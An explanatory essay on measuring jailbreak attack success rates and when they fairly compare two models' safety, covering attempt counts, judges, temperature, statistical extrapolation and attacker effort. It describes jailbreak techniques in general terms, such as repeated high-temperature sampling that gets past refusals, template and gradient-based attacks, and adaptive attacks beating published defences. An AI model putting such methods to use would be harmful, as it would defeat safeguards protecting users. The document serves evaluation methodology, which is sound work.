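# When attack success rates can fairly compare the safety of two models

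## What an attack success rate measures

An attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful goals that an attacker achieves against an AI model under stated rules. It comes from red teaming, in which people or programs attack a system to find out how it fails. Usually the test is of jailbreaking, which means using prompts to get a language model to produce material it would otherwise refuse to produce. If a tester makes 100 harmful requests and the model answers 40 of them, the ASR is 40%.

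Red teaming traditionally produced descriptions of weaknesses and of the prompts that expose them. Researchers now also use its numbers to score models. *ACTR* (2026), a paper on the safety of reasoning models in several languages, measures model safety by the ASR. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026), on a framework for testing AI agents, says that the rate "is comparable across models" and so allows a direct comparison of their safety.

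Suppose one model has an attack success rate of 40% and another has 65%. Whether the first is safer depends on what the testers did to each model and how they counted successes. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that such comparisons often don't support the conclusions people draw from them. In an earlier workshop paper, *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory*, Chouldechova and colleagues (2024) wrote more bluntly that these rates "generally should not be compared across time, settings, or systems". The later paper is more useful for choosing between two models because it also sets out conditions under which a comparison works.

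### The parts of a test

Suppose a bakery wants a language model on its website to answer customers' questions. The model will have the bakery's recipes in its instructions and must keep 100 of them secret. The owner is choosing between model A and model B, and pays someone to spend a day with each, trying to extract the secret recipes. The tester gets 40 of them from model A and 65 from model B.

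The model under attack is the *target model*, which papers on reinforcement learning call the victim. The *attacker* here is the person typing, but it can also be a program or another model. Each secret recipe is one *goal*, and an *attempt* is one try at a goal, here a single message and its reply. The *budget* is the limit on what the attacker can use, which the owner might set at ten messages per recipe. Other tests limit computation, time or money instead.

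The *judge* is the person or program that decides which replies count as successes. The owner could compare each reply with the recipe card. When there are thousands of replies, testers often use another language model as the judge, and *ACTR* uses OpenAI's GPT-4o. Judging can take discretion, because a reply may list the rye loaf's ingredients without the quantities, or give a complete and confident recipe for a rye loaf that is not the bakery's.

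All of this belongs in a *threat model*, a description of the attacker's goals, access, knowledge and resources, and what counts as success. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks along similar lines. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system and may only be able to send queries and read the results, like a customer at the bakery's chat window. Gray-box attackers fall in between.

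A published threat model can be quite narrow. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark, built for an industry consortium, in which the attacker submits one prompt, sees one reply, and has no access to the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) or to its operator's hidden instructions. The bakery's tester is a stronger attacker, able to read a refusal and try something else.

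An attack success rate is usually the share of goals achieved, not the share of attacks that succeed. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the number of goals for which at least one attempt succeeds, divided by the number of goals in the test. In the notation ASR@k, k is the number of attempts allowed per goal, so ASR@10 is the share of goals achieved at least once within ten attempts.

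Counting leaked recipes and counting replies that leak can give very different rates. If the bakery's tester sends all ten messages for each of the 100 recipes, and each of the 40 leaked recipes comes out exactly once, then ASR@10 is 40%, but only 40 of the 1,000 replies, or 4%, contain a secret. Some benchmarks report the share of replies. Maple and colleagues, for example, divide the number of violating responses by the number of responses to attack prompts, and also call the result the attack success rate.

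### Attackers that learn

The bakery's attacker is a person with a fixed level of skill. A *trained attacker* is a program that gets better at attacking through optimisation against a target. One way to train one is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained attackers this way in games between simulated robots. They stopped the victim from learning and had the attacker play against it repeatedly, rewarding the attacker for a win and penalising it for a loss or a draw. The attacker could see the victim's actions but not its internal workings. It trained for less than 3% as many time steps as the victim had.

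In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. An ordinary blocker won 47% of games against the runner. The trained attacker won 86% without ever standing up, by lying in positions that disrupted the runner's behaviour. Gleave and colleagues then blinded the runner to its opponent's position. The ordinary blocker now won 78% of games, but the blinded runner beat the trained attacker in 99%. The sighted runner is therefore more robust than the blinded one against the ordinary blocker, but much less robust against the trained attacker.

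*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI language model trained to attack other models. The attacker earns reward when it causes a valid failure in another model, for example by getting that model to obey instructions planted in a document. The defending models train at the same time and earn reward for resisting attacks and finishing their own task. The attacker may alter only what the threat model allows, typically a single search result or a few unimportant files, and may query the defender only a limited number of times. The ASR in this work is the percentage of test cases in which at least one attack succeeds. A rate from such a test depends on the target, how far the attacker's training had progressed, and which models it trained against.

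Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a harm rate depends jointly on the model, the procedure for eliciting harm, the scoring rule, the threat model and the way of sampling. The rate is therefore not a property of the model alone, and changing any of the other four factors can change it.

### Describing, inferring and judging

Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish three kinds of claim, which help show what the bakery's owner may conclude from 40 and 65. Their example uses the same two figures for two attack methods on one system, but the reasoning also applies to one attack on two models.

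The *descriptive* claim is that in this test, as scored by this judge, this attacker got 40 recipes from model A and 65 from model B. The claim is true if the counting is right, but it is of little use to the owner, who will not face this tester again.

An *inferential* claim extends to attacks that nobody ran, such as those that use other recipes or wordings, or those that next month's customers might try. The test results are then a sample, and the claim is about the population they came from. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) makes a related distinction for ordinary question-and-answer benchmarks, between a model's accuracy on the fixed set of questions and its accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. The uncertainty is larger for the wider population because the estimate also depends on which questions happened to be in the set.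 A difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant on the benchmark but not across the wider population.

Even a large set of test cases may measure the wrong thing. Kaur asks for enough cases to tell a signal from noise, but also requires that the test inputs represent what the model will receive in use, and that a good result reflect some general robustness rather than a learned ability to pass this test. A model that has learned only to refuse the tester's favourite phrasing would do well in the bakery's trial but badly when used in the shop.

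Calling model A *safer* is a value judgement, which the rate alone can't settle. Similarly, a drug that keeps more patients alive may still be the worse choice because of its side effects or price. For AI models, Maple and colleagues distinguish a hazard (a category of harm), an attack (the means of inducing it) and a risk, which combines the likelihood of a harmful outcome with its severity. An ASR that counts every goal equally leaves severity out. Model A's 40 recipes could matter more than model B's 65 if A's include the cake whose sales cover the rent and B's are all for plain bread.

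### What the rate is an estimate of

To say when the inference and the judgement are sound, Chouldechova and colleagues borrow from the social sciences, which have long had to measure things nobody can observe directly, such as democracy or intelligence. They treat an observed rate as an estimate of an *attack success probability*, which is the *estimand*. This probability has no definite value until someone specifies the success criteria *s*, a distribution of goals *D* and the attack conditions *C*, which together make up what they call a probabilistic threat model.

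| Part of the threat model | In the bakery | What stands in for it during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Success criteria, *s* | The reply would let a competent baker make the product | The judge, *J* |
| Distribution of goals, *D* | The secrets that people will try to get, in the proportions in which they will try | The 100 recipes on the list |
| Attack conditions, *C* | A customer at the chat window, with ten messages per recipe | The tester's two days of work |

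In simple notation, let *g* be a goal drawn at random from *D*, and let *r* be what model A produces when an attacker works on *g* under conditions *C*. The criteria *s* give 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The estimand for model A is then

α(A) = Pr[ *s*(*r*, *g*) = 1 ],

the probability that the attack achieves a goal. The measured rate puts the judge in place of *s* and averages over the *n* goals in the test:

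ASR(A) = (number of the *n* test goals that *J* marks as achieved) ÷ *n*.

If the attacker has several attempts, *r* stands for the whole set of replies and *s* gives 1 when any of them succeeds. The bakery owner has ASR(A) = 0.40 and ASR(B) = 0.65, and wants to know whether α(A) is smaller than α(B). Anyone who ranks two models is using their ASRs as evidence about these two probabilities, which cannot be observed directly.

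The notation distinguishes two kinds of mistake. The measured rate can differ from α because the judge errs or the list of goals is a poor sample. The measurement can also be accurate but α have little to do with safety. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of defining undesirable behaviour as any response that contains the word "hibiscus". A simple program could apply this definition without error, but ranking models by it would not show which is safer.

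### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues offer a sufficient condition for a meaningful comparison, in two parts.

*Conceptual coherence* requires that the estimands α(A) and α(B) can be meaningfully compared and that the comparison bears on the claim about safety. In the medical analogy, a trial might report three-year survival for patients on the standard treatment and two-year survival for patients on a new one. Everyone who is alive after three years was also alive after two, so the two-year figure would be at least as high even if both groups took the same drug. A bigger trial would narrow the margin of error but would still compare the wrong quantities, so significance tests alone cannot make a bad comparison valid.

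An attack success rate depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. Any request that succeeds on the first attempt also counts as a success within ten, so the rate over ten attempts is at least as high as the rate over one. Comparing the two is like comparing one drug's two-year survival rate with another's three-year rate, which no medical journal would accept. Some jailbreak research makes this kind of comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues found a well-known paper that allowed one attack 392 responses per request and its rival only one.

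Coherence can also fail over time. In version 0.5 of the MLCommons benchmark, attacks lowered the share of safe responses by 19.8 percentage points on average, and in version 1.0 the drop was 7.57 points. Maple and colleagues warn against reporting this as progress because the two versions used different models, prompts, attacks and judging systems.

*Measurement validity* requires each ASR to measure its estimand, α, well. A judge that makes more mistakes on one model's replies than on the other's can produce a gap between the ASRs of two equally vulnerable models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter that restates the framework, gives the example of inferring that a model with an ASR of 0.12 is safer than one with an ASR of 0.31. It calls such a comparison valid if both figures use the same way of counting attempts, the same distribution of goals and the same concept of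 success, and if the judge is equally good on both models at recognising real successes and avoiding false alarms.

Running the same test on two models does not guarantee a fair comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a developer who trains a new version of a model on data that happen to include the test questions. Both versions then take the same test, but it no longer measures in the new version what it measured in the old one.

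A fair comparison doesn't need identical procedures either. To measure how often a system produces toxic speech in Canada, an evaluator needs one definition of toxic speech but different test material in English and French. Similarly, if the bakery's owner cares about a determined customer who adapts to the model's replies, the tester should send different messages to A and B but keep the customer's skill and allowance the same. If the owner cares about one particular message circulating online, both models should receive the same wording.

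Comparable estimands and good measurement are together sufficient for a meaningful comparison, but only comparable estimands are strictly necessary. Without them, the two rates don't measure a common quantity. Poorly measured rates can still rank the models correctly if the errors are small relative to the real gap or affect both models equally, but a reader who sees only the two percentages can't tell whether this is the case.

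### Finding a flaw and ranking models

Much red teaming does not need to meet these conditions because it is not meant to compare anything. If the tester gets one recipe out of model A, then model A can leak recipes, regardless of how many messages it took or whether the list of recipes was representative. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red teaming an "existence proof". The judging only has to be right about this one success. However, Nguyen and colleagues note that a successful example does not establish how consistently an attack works across requests and models, or how much effort it takes.

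Adapting an attack to each target also helps to find flaws, but it makes a ranking of the targets unreliable. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and against instructions hidden in a model's inputs. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

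That is strong evidence against the original claims of robustness. It would be weak evidence about which of the 12 defences is best, because the researchers chose whichever attack they thought most likely to work against each one. They also tested each defence using the procedure from the paper that proposed it, and gave the attacker ample computing power because they wanted to know whether an attacker could break the defence, not how hard that would be. Nasr and colleagues therefore caution that their numbers are not necessarily comparable across defences.

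Microsoft's red team makes a similar distinction in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which lists "AI red teaming is not safety benchmarking" as one of its lessons. A benchmark measures harms that are already defined, while a red team can look for kinds of harm that no test covers yet.

An unsuccessful search is harder to interpret than a successful one. If the tester had got nothing out of model A, the owner would have learned only that this tester failed within this budget. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that failing to find risks does not imply that the risks are low, and that who is on the red team, what instructions they receive and how many rounds of attack they run can change the outcome significantly. As Kaur works out, how much a clean result should reassure anyone depends on how likely the test was to catch an unsafe model.

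### How equal models can get unequal scores

Suppose now that the bakery's two models are in truth equally prone to leak. The scores of 40 and 65 could still arise:

- because the tester made more attempts on each of model B's recipes;
- because each attempt on B had more computation or more skilled work behind it;
- because a trained attacker had reached full strength against B and was still improving against A when its training stopped;
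- because the tester developed the messages on B and merely reused them on A;
- because replies, samples of recipes and training runs vary by chance;
- because some recipes on the list were never secret, and B quite properly gave them out;
- because the judge took recipes that B had invented for real ones.

Each of these can also work in the other direction and hide a real difference between the models, or reverse it.

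## How the number of attempts changes the comparison

Extra attempts alone could explain nearly all of the gap between the bakery's scores of 40 and 65. Suppose that every recipe in both models has a 5% chance of leaking per message. The tester should expect to get about 40 of the 100 recipes with ten messages per recipe and about 64 with twenty, even though the models are identical.

Giving both models the same number of attempts removes this error, but the tester still has to choose the number. The choice matters because one model can be safer over a single attempt and the other over a hundred.

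### From one goal to a whole test

Let *p* be the probability that one attempt at a goal succeeds. The attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*. If a second attempt has the same chance and does not depend on the first, both fail with probability (1 − *p*)², and *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The attacker achieves the goal unless every attempt fails, so

Pr[success within *k* attempts] = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

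Under this formula, a small chance of success grows quickly with the number of attempts. Nguyen and colleagues give an example in which a 1% chance per attempt becomes a roughly 60% chance of at least one success over 90 attempts, although no single attempt has become more effective.

A test has many goals, and some are easier than others. If there are *n* goals and goal *i* has probability *p*ᵢ, the expected ASR@k is the average of the individual curves:

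ASR@k = (1/*n*) × Σ [1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*k*].

ASR@1 is the average of the *p*ᵢ, but that average is not enough to work out the rate for more attempts. If each of the bakery's recipes leaks on 10% of attempts, ASR@1 is 10% and ASR@10 is 65%. If ten recipes always leak and the other 90 never do, ASR@1 and ASR@10 are both 10%. Extra attempts at a recipe the attacker already has don't raise the rate, so any increase has to come from recipes that are hard but possible to get.

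### How a ranking reverses

Now suppose that Model A reveals each of the 100 recipes with probability 0.05 per message, while Model B reveals 20 of them with probability 0.5 per message and never reveals the other 80.

| Messages per recipe | ASR of model A | ASR of model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 4 | 18.5% | 18.8% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 19.4% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 20.0% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 20.0% |

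With one message per recipe, model B leaks twice as much as model A. From five messages on, A leaks more, and after a hundred the attacker has nearly every recipe from A but only 20 from B. A is therefore safer against a customer who asks once, but not against a rival baker who has time to send many messages.

*Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives a similar example about writing code, where success is desirable. One hypothetical model solves three problems with probabilities 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9, and another solves them with probabilities 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25. The first model leads by 53% to 13% on one attempt. With 20 attempts it trails by 67% to 84%, because it still rarely solves the first problem, on which it succeeds once in a thousand tries.

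*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) derives a more general version. It assigns each harmful request a barrier, which is higher when an attempt is less likely to succeed. If two models have the same average barrier, the one whose barriers vary more looks less safe when the attacker has few attempts and safer when the attacker has many. This is because some of its requests are so easy that they succeed almost immediately, while others are so hard that they still fail after many attempts.

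The ranking of two real models can also reverse as the number of attempts grows. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 10,000 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For an attack that randomly changes the text of a request, their fitted curves imply one-attempt success rates of about 15% for GPT-4.1-mini and 5% for Llama, so Llama looks much safer. With 1,000 attempts per request, however, the measured rates were 92.6% for GPT-4.1-mini and 97.6% for Llama. The fitted curves cross at about 50 attempts.

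This reversal is somewhat uncertain. With a different judge, the implied one-attempt rates were about 13% and 3%, and the rates over 1,000 attempts were nearly equal, at 88.6% and 88.0%. GPT-4.1-mini also had a higher limit on reply length. But under both judges, Llama's large advantage on one attempt had disappeared by the thousandth, so the one-attempt rates would have been a poor guide for anyone worried about a persistent attacker.

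Rankings of attacks are just as unstable. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the random-change attack did worse with one attempt than an attack from a model trained to write adversarial text, but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. Nguyen and colleagues varied the number and arrangement of attempts for two attacks on Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model. An attack that wraps the request in fiction scored 32% with one reply per request, while an attack that repeatedly rewords the request scored 64% with five separate searches of up to five rounds each. When the fiction attack got five replies per request and the rewording attack got only one search of up to five rounds, they scored 66% and 16%. The rewording attack lost four of its starting points as well as most of its attempts, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the change came from the number of attempts alone.

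### The best of 392 replies against one

A 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues compared two attacks, giving one 392 replies per request and the other only one. The paper's new attack leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings the model uses to generate its reply. It drew eight replies from each of 49 combinations of settings. A scoring model then picked the most promising of the 392 replies, and a judge decided whether that reply was a success. The rival attack optimises a string of characters added to the request. It ran for 500 steps, and the model then generated one reply using the final string. On Llama 2 13B Chat, an older Meta model, the new attack succeeded on 89% of requests and its rival on 31%.

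Chouldechova and colleagues point out that an attack that works only once in a hundred tries would still succeed on 98% of requests if it had 392 tries at each. So we can't tell from the two figures which attack is more effective. The rival attack had produced 500 strings along the way, and a fairer comparison would have taken 392 of them and counted a success if any worked.

To test whether the generation settings themselves mattered, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on 100 requests, drawing 49 replies to each request at each setting. The most important setting was *temperature*, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the one-attempt rate stayed near 0.2 at all but the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 replies rose steadily with temperature.

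The success rate for many attempts can rise while the rate for one attempt stays flat if the successes are spread differently across requests. At a higher temperature, many requests that had often worked became less likely to work, while others that had practically never worked began to work occasionally. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average rate for one attempt.

Suppose that in the bakery, at a low sampling temperature, 20 recipes always leak and 80 never do. ASR@1 and ASR@50 are both 20%. At a higher temperature, the 20 weak recipes leak 80% of the time and the other 80 leak 5% of the time. ASR@1 is still 20%, but ASR@50 rises to about 94%, because a recipe that leaks 5% of the time has about a 92% chance of leaking at least once in 50 tries.

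The attack conditions should therefore specify the temperature as well as the number of attempts. If the bakery fixes the temperature of its chat window, the tester should use that temperature for both models. If attackers can set the temperature, as they can with a downloaded model, the tester should let the attacker choose it.

### Asking the same question fifty times

Some elaborate jailbreaks may score highly because of repeated attempts. Chu and colleagues (2024) compared 17 jailbreak methods using about 50 attempts per request. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the best method scored 88% and most of the others scored below 60%. The baseline for plain requests was 31%, but it used only one reply per request. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 requests from that study to the same model 50 times each, with no jailbreak, at a temperature of 2.0. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the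 requests.

The 83% and 88% come from different judges, so the small gap between them means little. The flat average also doesn't explain all of the 83%, since this 7B model's one-attempt rate rose more with temperature than the 13B model's. Still, a jailbreak that needs 50 attempts should at least beat 50 plain requests at the same settings before anyone credits its method.

It is harder to say how many of those successes were real. Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar experiment on Llama 2 7B Chat with 50 plain requests, at a lower temperature of 0.8. With one reply per request, none of their three automated judges found any successes. With 100 replies per request, the success rate was 100% under a judge that only checks for the absence of refusal phrases, 80% under a trained classifier, and 50% under a language model following written scoring rules. One of the researchers read the replies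 informally and put the rate at about 42%. Repetition does seem to get past many refusals, but each extra reply also gives the judge another chance to make a mistake.

### Predicting the rate for many attempts

Testing thousands of attempts per goal is expensive, so researchers try to predict the rate from fewer. If a tester has made *m* attempts at a goal and *c* of them succeeded, an unbiased estimate of the chance of success within *k* attempts is

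1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*),

where C(*m*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *m*. The fraction is the chance that *k* attempts drawn at random from the *m* would all be failures. As Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, note, this works only up to *k* = *m*. A hundred attempts per goal can't give an unbiased estimate of ASR@1000 this way.

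Using the observed share *c*/*m* as *p* in the formula can underestimate the risk on hard goals. If a recipe has not leaked in 100 messages, this gives *p* = 0, which implies that it will never leak. But a recipe with a true 0.5% chance of leaking per message would get through 100 messages without leaking 61% of the time, and through 1,000 less than 1% of the time.

The prediction depends on how many such goals there are. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied attacks on several models using 159 harmful requests. For any one request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially. For the whole set, the shortfall from complete success often shrinks much more slowly, in proportion to a power of *k*, the number of attempts. They proved that this slower decline occurs if, and under mild conditions only if, enough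 requests have success probabilities near zero, distributed in a particular way. Llama 3 8B was an exception because the attack succeeded on every request within the available attempts, leaving no group of very hard requests to slow the decline.

Earlier researchers often predicted the rate by fitting a straight line to the results on logarithmic axes. Kazdan and colleagues object that the points used for the fit aren't independent, because they all come from the same attempts, and that a pattern which dominates at small *k* can disappear at large *k*. They instead estimate the distribution of *p* across goals.

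Feng and colleagues take the same approach to jailbreaks in a method they call SABER. It rests on two assumptions. Each goal has a fixed *p*, with every attempt an independent draw, and the values of *p* across goals follow a Beta distribution. This is a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1, with density proportional to *p*^(α−1) × (1 − *p*)^(β−1). The parameters α and β set its shape. (This α has nothing to do with the attack success probability α(A) defined earlier.)

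Averaging (1 − *p*)^*k* over the Beta distribution gives the share of goals that survive *k* attempts. For large *k* it is approximately

1 − ASR@k ≈ *C* × *k*^(−α),

where *C* is a constant that depends on α and β. Feng and colleagues write *N* for the number of attempts, so this is their *N*^(−α) law.

The parameter α measures how fast the share of surviving goals falls as attempts increase. Ten times as many attempts multiply that share by 10^(−α). For the random-change attack under the first judge, α was 0.37 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.81 for Llama. A tenfold increase therefore leaves about 43% of the surviving goals unbroken on GPT-4.1-mini but only about 15% on Llama, which is why Llama lost its early advantage. When α is small, many goals have a *p* close to zero and the attack success rate climbs slowly. At one point the paper describes a small α as a sign of rapid growth, which contradicts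 its own formula.

To estimate α and β, the researchers look for the values that make the observed numbers of successes most probable. A goal with no successes in 100 attempts then counts as evidence that *p* is small, not as proof that it is zero. Their preferred "anchored" estimator starts from the rate measured over *m* attempts and uses only α to extend it:

ASR@k ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@m) × (*m*/*k*)^α.

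For example, if an attack succeeds on 60% of goals within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the predicted success rate within 1,000 attempts is 84%.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 12 combinations of three attacks, two models and two judges. They predicted ASR@1000 from 100 attempts per request and compared the result with the rate from their 10,000 real attempts. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for the shortcut that treats the observed share as *p*. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but the 12 errors in its results average 1.66, as in the abstract.)

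An average error of under two points, though impressive for a tenfold extrapolation, may still be too large to rank two models. The worst of the 12 predictions, for GPT-4.1-mini under the random-change attack and the second judge, was 82.5%, while the measured rate was 88.6%. For Llama, the prediction was 88.9% and the measured rate was 88.0%. Someone relying on the predictions would have concluded that GPT-4.1-mini was safer by more than six points, when the measured rates were almost equal.

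### Where the prediction fails

Under a Beta distribution, no goal has a *p* of exactly zero, so the predicted rate always approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows. Model B in the bakery example breaks this assumption because it never reveals 80 of its recipes. Fitting the Beta distribution to 100 messages per recipe and extending the curve would give about 27% for 1,000 messages and 33% for 10,000, while the true rate stays at 20%. Feng and colleagues describe an extension with a separate share of unbreakable goals, which makes the curve level off. That share is hard to estimate because a recipe that leaks once in 10,000 messages will almost always look unbreakable after 100.

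In their own statistical checks, the Beta distribution fitted acceptably in nine of the 12 combinations. In the other three, too many requests succeeded almost always or almost never for it to fit. The predictions for these three were still fairly accurate. Across all the experiments, however, the method underestimated the rate more often than it overestimated it, which is the worse error for a safety test.

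The assumption of independent attempts is a more serious limitation. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that use the results of earlier attempts, such as adaptive jailbreaks. Suppose the bakery's tester starts with a 1% chance of getting a recipe and learns enough from each refusal to raise the next attempt's chance by one percentage point. The chance of success within ten messages is then 43%, compared with just under 10% for a tester who learns nothing. Dependence can also make repetition less useful, since resending a message doesn't help the attacker if the model always gives the same reply to it.

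A tester can still measure ASR@k directly for an attacker that learns. But the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and any prediction based on it fail, because each goal no longer has one fixed *p*.

The curve also depends on which requests are tested. Feng and colleagues stress that α and β describe a particular set of requests under a particular attack, model and judge. An α estimated from requests for secret recipes would not predict how often the same model insults customers. Biroli shows that once the attacker has enough attempts to succeed on nearly every request, the curve depends on the single hardest request in the set and bends sharply upwards towards 100%. The bend comes later in larger sets, so it is easy to mistake an effect of the test set for a property of the model.

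Biroli also tested how far the Beta method can extrapolate, using 400 requests and two small Qwen models from Alibaba. The attack mostly added random noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt. When extrapolating from 100 attempts to as many as 10,000, the Beta method's estimate of the surviving share of requests was typically off by a factor of about 1.7 on one model and 1.9 on the other. Biroli's own five-parameter statistical model was off by a factor of about 1.2. The exponent that SABER treats as fixed rose from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 at several hundred. SABER's good results at 1,000 attempts therefore may not hold at 10,000 or for another kind of attack.

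### Which number of attempts to use

The number of attempts should match what the attacker in the threat model can do. ASR@1 suits a customer who asks once and gives up, or a service that closes an account after the first suspicious message. ASR@10 suits the bakery's limit of ten messages. An attacker who can run a script unnoticed may get thousands of attempts, and no operator can limit attempts on a model that people run on their own computers. In these cases, the share of goals the attacker can ever achieve matters more than how often attempts succeed.

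The comparison also depends on whether only the first success does harm or every success does. Suppose a thousand customers each send one message asking for the same secret recipe. If the owner is worried about the recipe becoming public, one leak does all the damage, so the relevant number of attempts is 1,000, even though each customer tried only once. Rude replies, however, each do separate damage. Their expected number depends only on the average chance per message, so an owner worried about them should compare ASR@1. With the probabilities in the table above, model A would be better at avoiding rude replies but worse at keeping the recipe secret.

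These figures treat attempts as interchangeable, although one attempt may cost far more than another.

### When one curve lies below another

The threat model rarely fixes the number of attempts exactly, so Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting the whole curve of successes against attempts. If model A's curve is below model B's at every number of attempts the attacker might have, A is harder to break with that attack, on those goals and according to that judge, and the owner doesn't have to choose one number. A's curve is certain to be lower if every goal has a lower *p* on A than on B, which a tester can check by recording results for each goal. If the curves cross within the range, the owner has to decide which side of the crossing matters.

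A curve supports a ranking only up to the number of attempts the tester measured. In the bakery's table, a tester who stopped at four messages per recipe would have seen model A's curve below model B's at every point.

Curves also bunch together near 100%, where a gap of a few points can hide a large difference in how many attempts the attack needed. Feng and colleagues suggest reporting the number of attempts it takes to reach a given success rate. By their fitted curves, the random-change attack needs about two attempts per request to reach 20% on GPT-4.1-mini and about five on Llama. Under the same judge, it needed 484 attempts to reach 95% on Llama, and it had not reached 95% on GPT-4.1-mini after 1,000.

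## How attacker effort is counted and held equal

The bakery's tester could send ten messages per recipe to each model and still work much harder on one than on the other. Ten versions of "what goes into the rye loaf?" take a minute to type, while ten messages that each exploit something in the last refusal could take an afternoon. If the tester sent the quick messages to model A and the slow ones to model B, the difference between their scores of 40 and 65 would partly reflect how long the tester spent on each.

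One step of an automated attack can take much more computation than one step of another. A *template attack* puts the request into a ready-made wrapper and sends it. A *gradient-based attack* uses the model's weights to choose characters to add to the request, and may test more than a hundred candidate strings on the model before generating one full reply. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) counts each of these procedures as one step. Against an 8-billion-parameter model with no safety training, both attacks succeeded on every request within ten steps, but the gradient-based attack needed 6.4 times as much computation to succeed on half of them.

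When one program attacks both models with the same settings, an equal number of attempts is closer to equal effort. The unit used to count effort matters more when a person decides where to spend the time, when the models differ in size or price, or when the two rates come from different studies.

As with the number of attempts, a tester can fix the effort and compare success rates, or fix a success rate and compare the effort needed to reach it. Either way, the tester needs a unit for measuring effort, and researchers have used four.

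| Unit | What it captures | What it misses | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to the target | How often the attacker contacts the model, and so risks a block | Work between calls, and the length of each call | A hosted model that limits or watches its users |
| Expert hours | Skill and invention | Differences between experts, and the computing they use | Safeguards that only skilled people can get past |
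| Money | Everything with a price, in one sum | Free labour and tools the attacker already has | An attacker choosing between paid services |
| Computation | The work of every model in the attack | Human labour and limits on access | A downloaded model on the attacker's own hardware |

### Calls to the target

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing black-box attacks at an equal number of calls to the target. Every reply the target generates counts as a call, including refusals, blocked replies and replies that an attack uses for practice. Ten replies in one batch count as ten calls. The attack on each request ends at its first success or when it has used up its budget, usually 100 calls.

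One argument for counting calls to the target is that every black-box attack has to make them, while only some use a second model to write prompts. Another is that calls are scarce in practice, because companies limit how fast a customer can send requests and may suspend an account that keeps sending suspicious ones. The bakery's owner could do the same at the chat window, but can't control how much computing a customer uses at home.

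He et al. ran 11 attacks against five models. On Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, they compared random changes to the text with a tree search, in which a language model writes several rewordings of a request and develops the promising ones. After five calls per request, the tree search had a success rate of 60.5%, compared with 43.5% for the random changes. After 100 calls, the random changes were ahead, at 96.0% to 91.5%.

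On a second set of requests, the attacks' ranking by average success rate across all five models also changed with the number of calls allowed. An attack that rewrites its prompt after each refusal ranked last of eight with one call, third with five and sixth with 100. The call budget can therefore change which attack a developer picks for comparing models.

Attacks that make the same number of calls to the target can differ greatly in their other work, so He et al. count calls to the attacker's own model separately. On Llama-3.1-8B, the attack that needed the fewest target calls succeeded on 60% of requests with one call each, but first made about 17 calls per request to its attacker model. The rewriting attack needed a budget of 13 target calls to reach the same rate, but averaged only about seven attacker calls. An owner who counted only messages to the target would see the work of the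 rewriting attack but almost none of the first attack's.

The count can also leave out human labour. A set of eight templates that disguise requests as computer code succeeded on 95.5% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B, with at most eight target calls per request and no attacker model. He et al. acknowledge that their unit excludes the work of inventing the templates, as well as the length and price of each call. In their tests, models that reason before answering could generate up to 3,072 tokens (short pieces of text) per call, three times the limit for the others.

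### Expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reports how long its experts need to find a *universal jailbreak*, an attack that works across a range of harmful requests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart on requests for help with biological misuse. Experts broke the earlier system in 10 minutes with a publicly known weakness. Breaking the later one took them more than seven hours and required a new attack. Both attacks worked about equally well, so success rates alone would have made the systems look equally safe.

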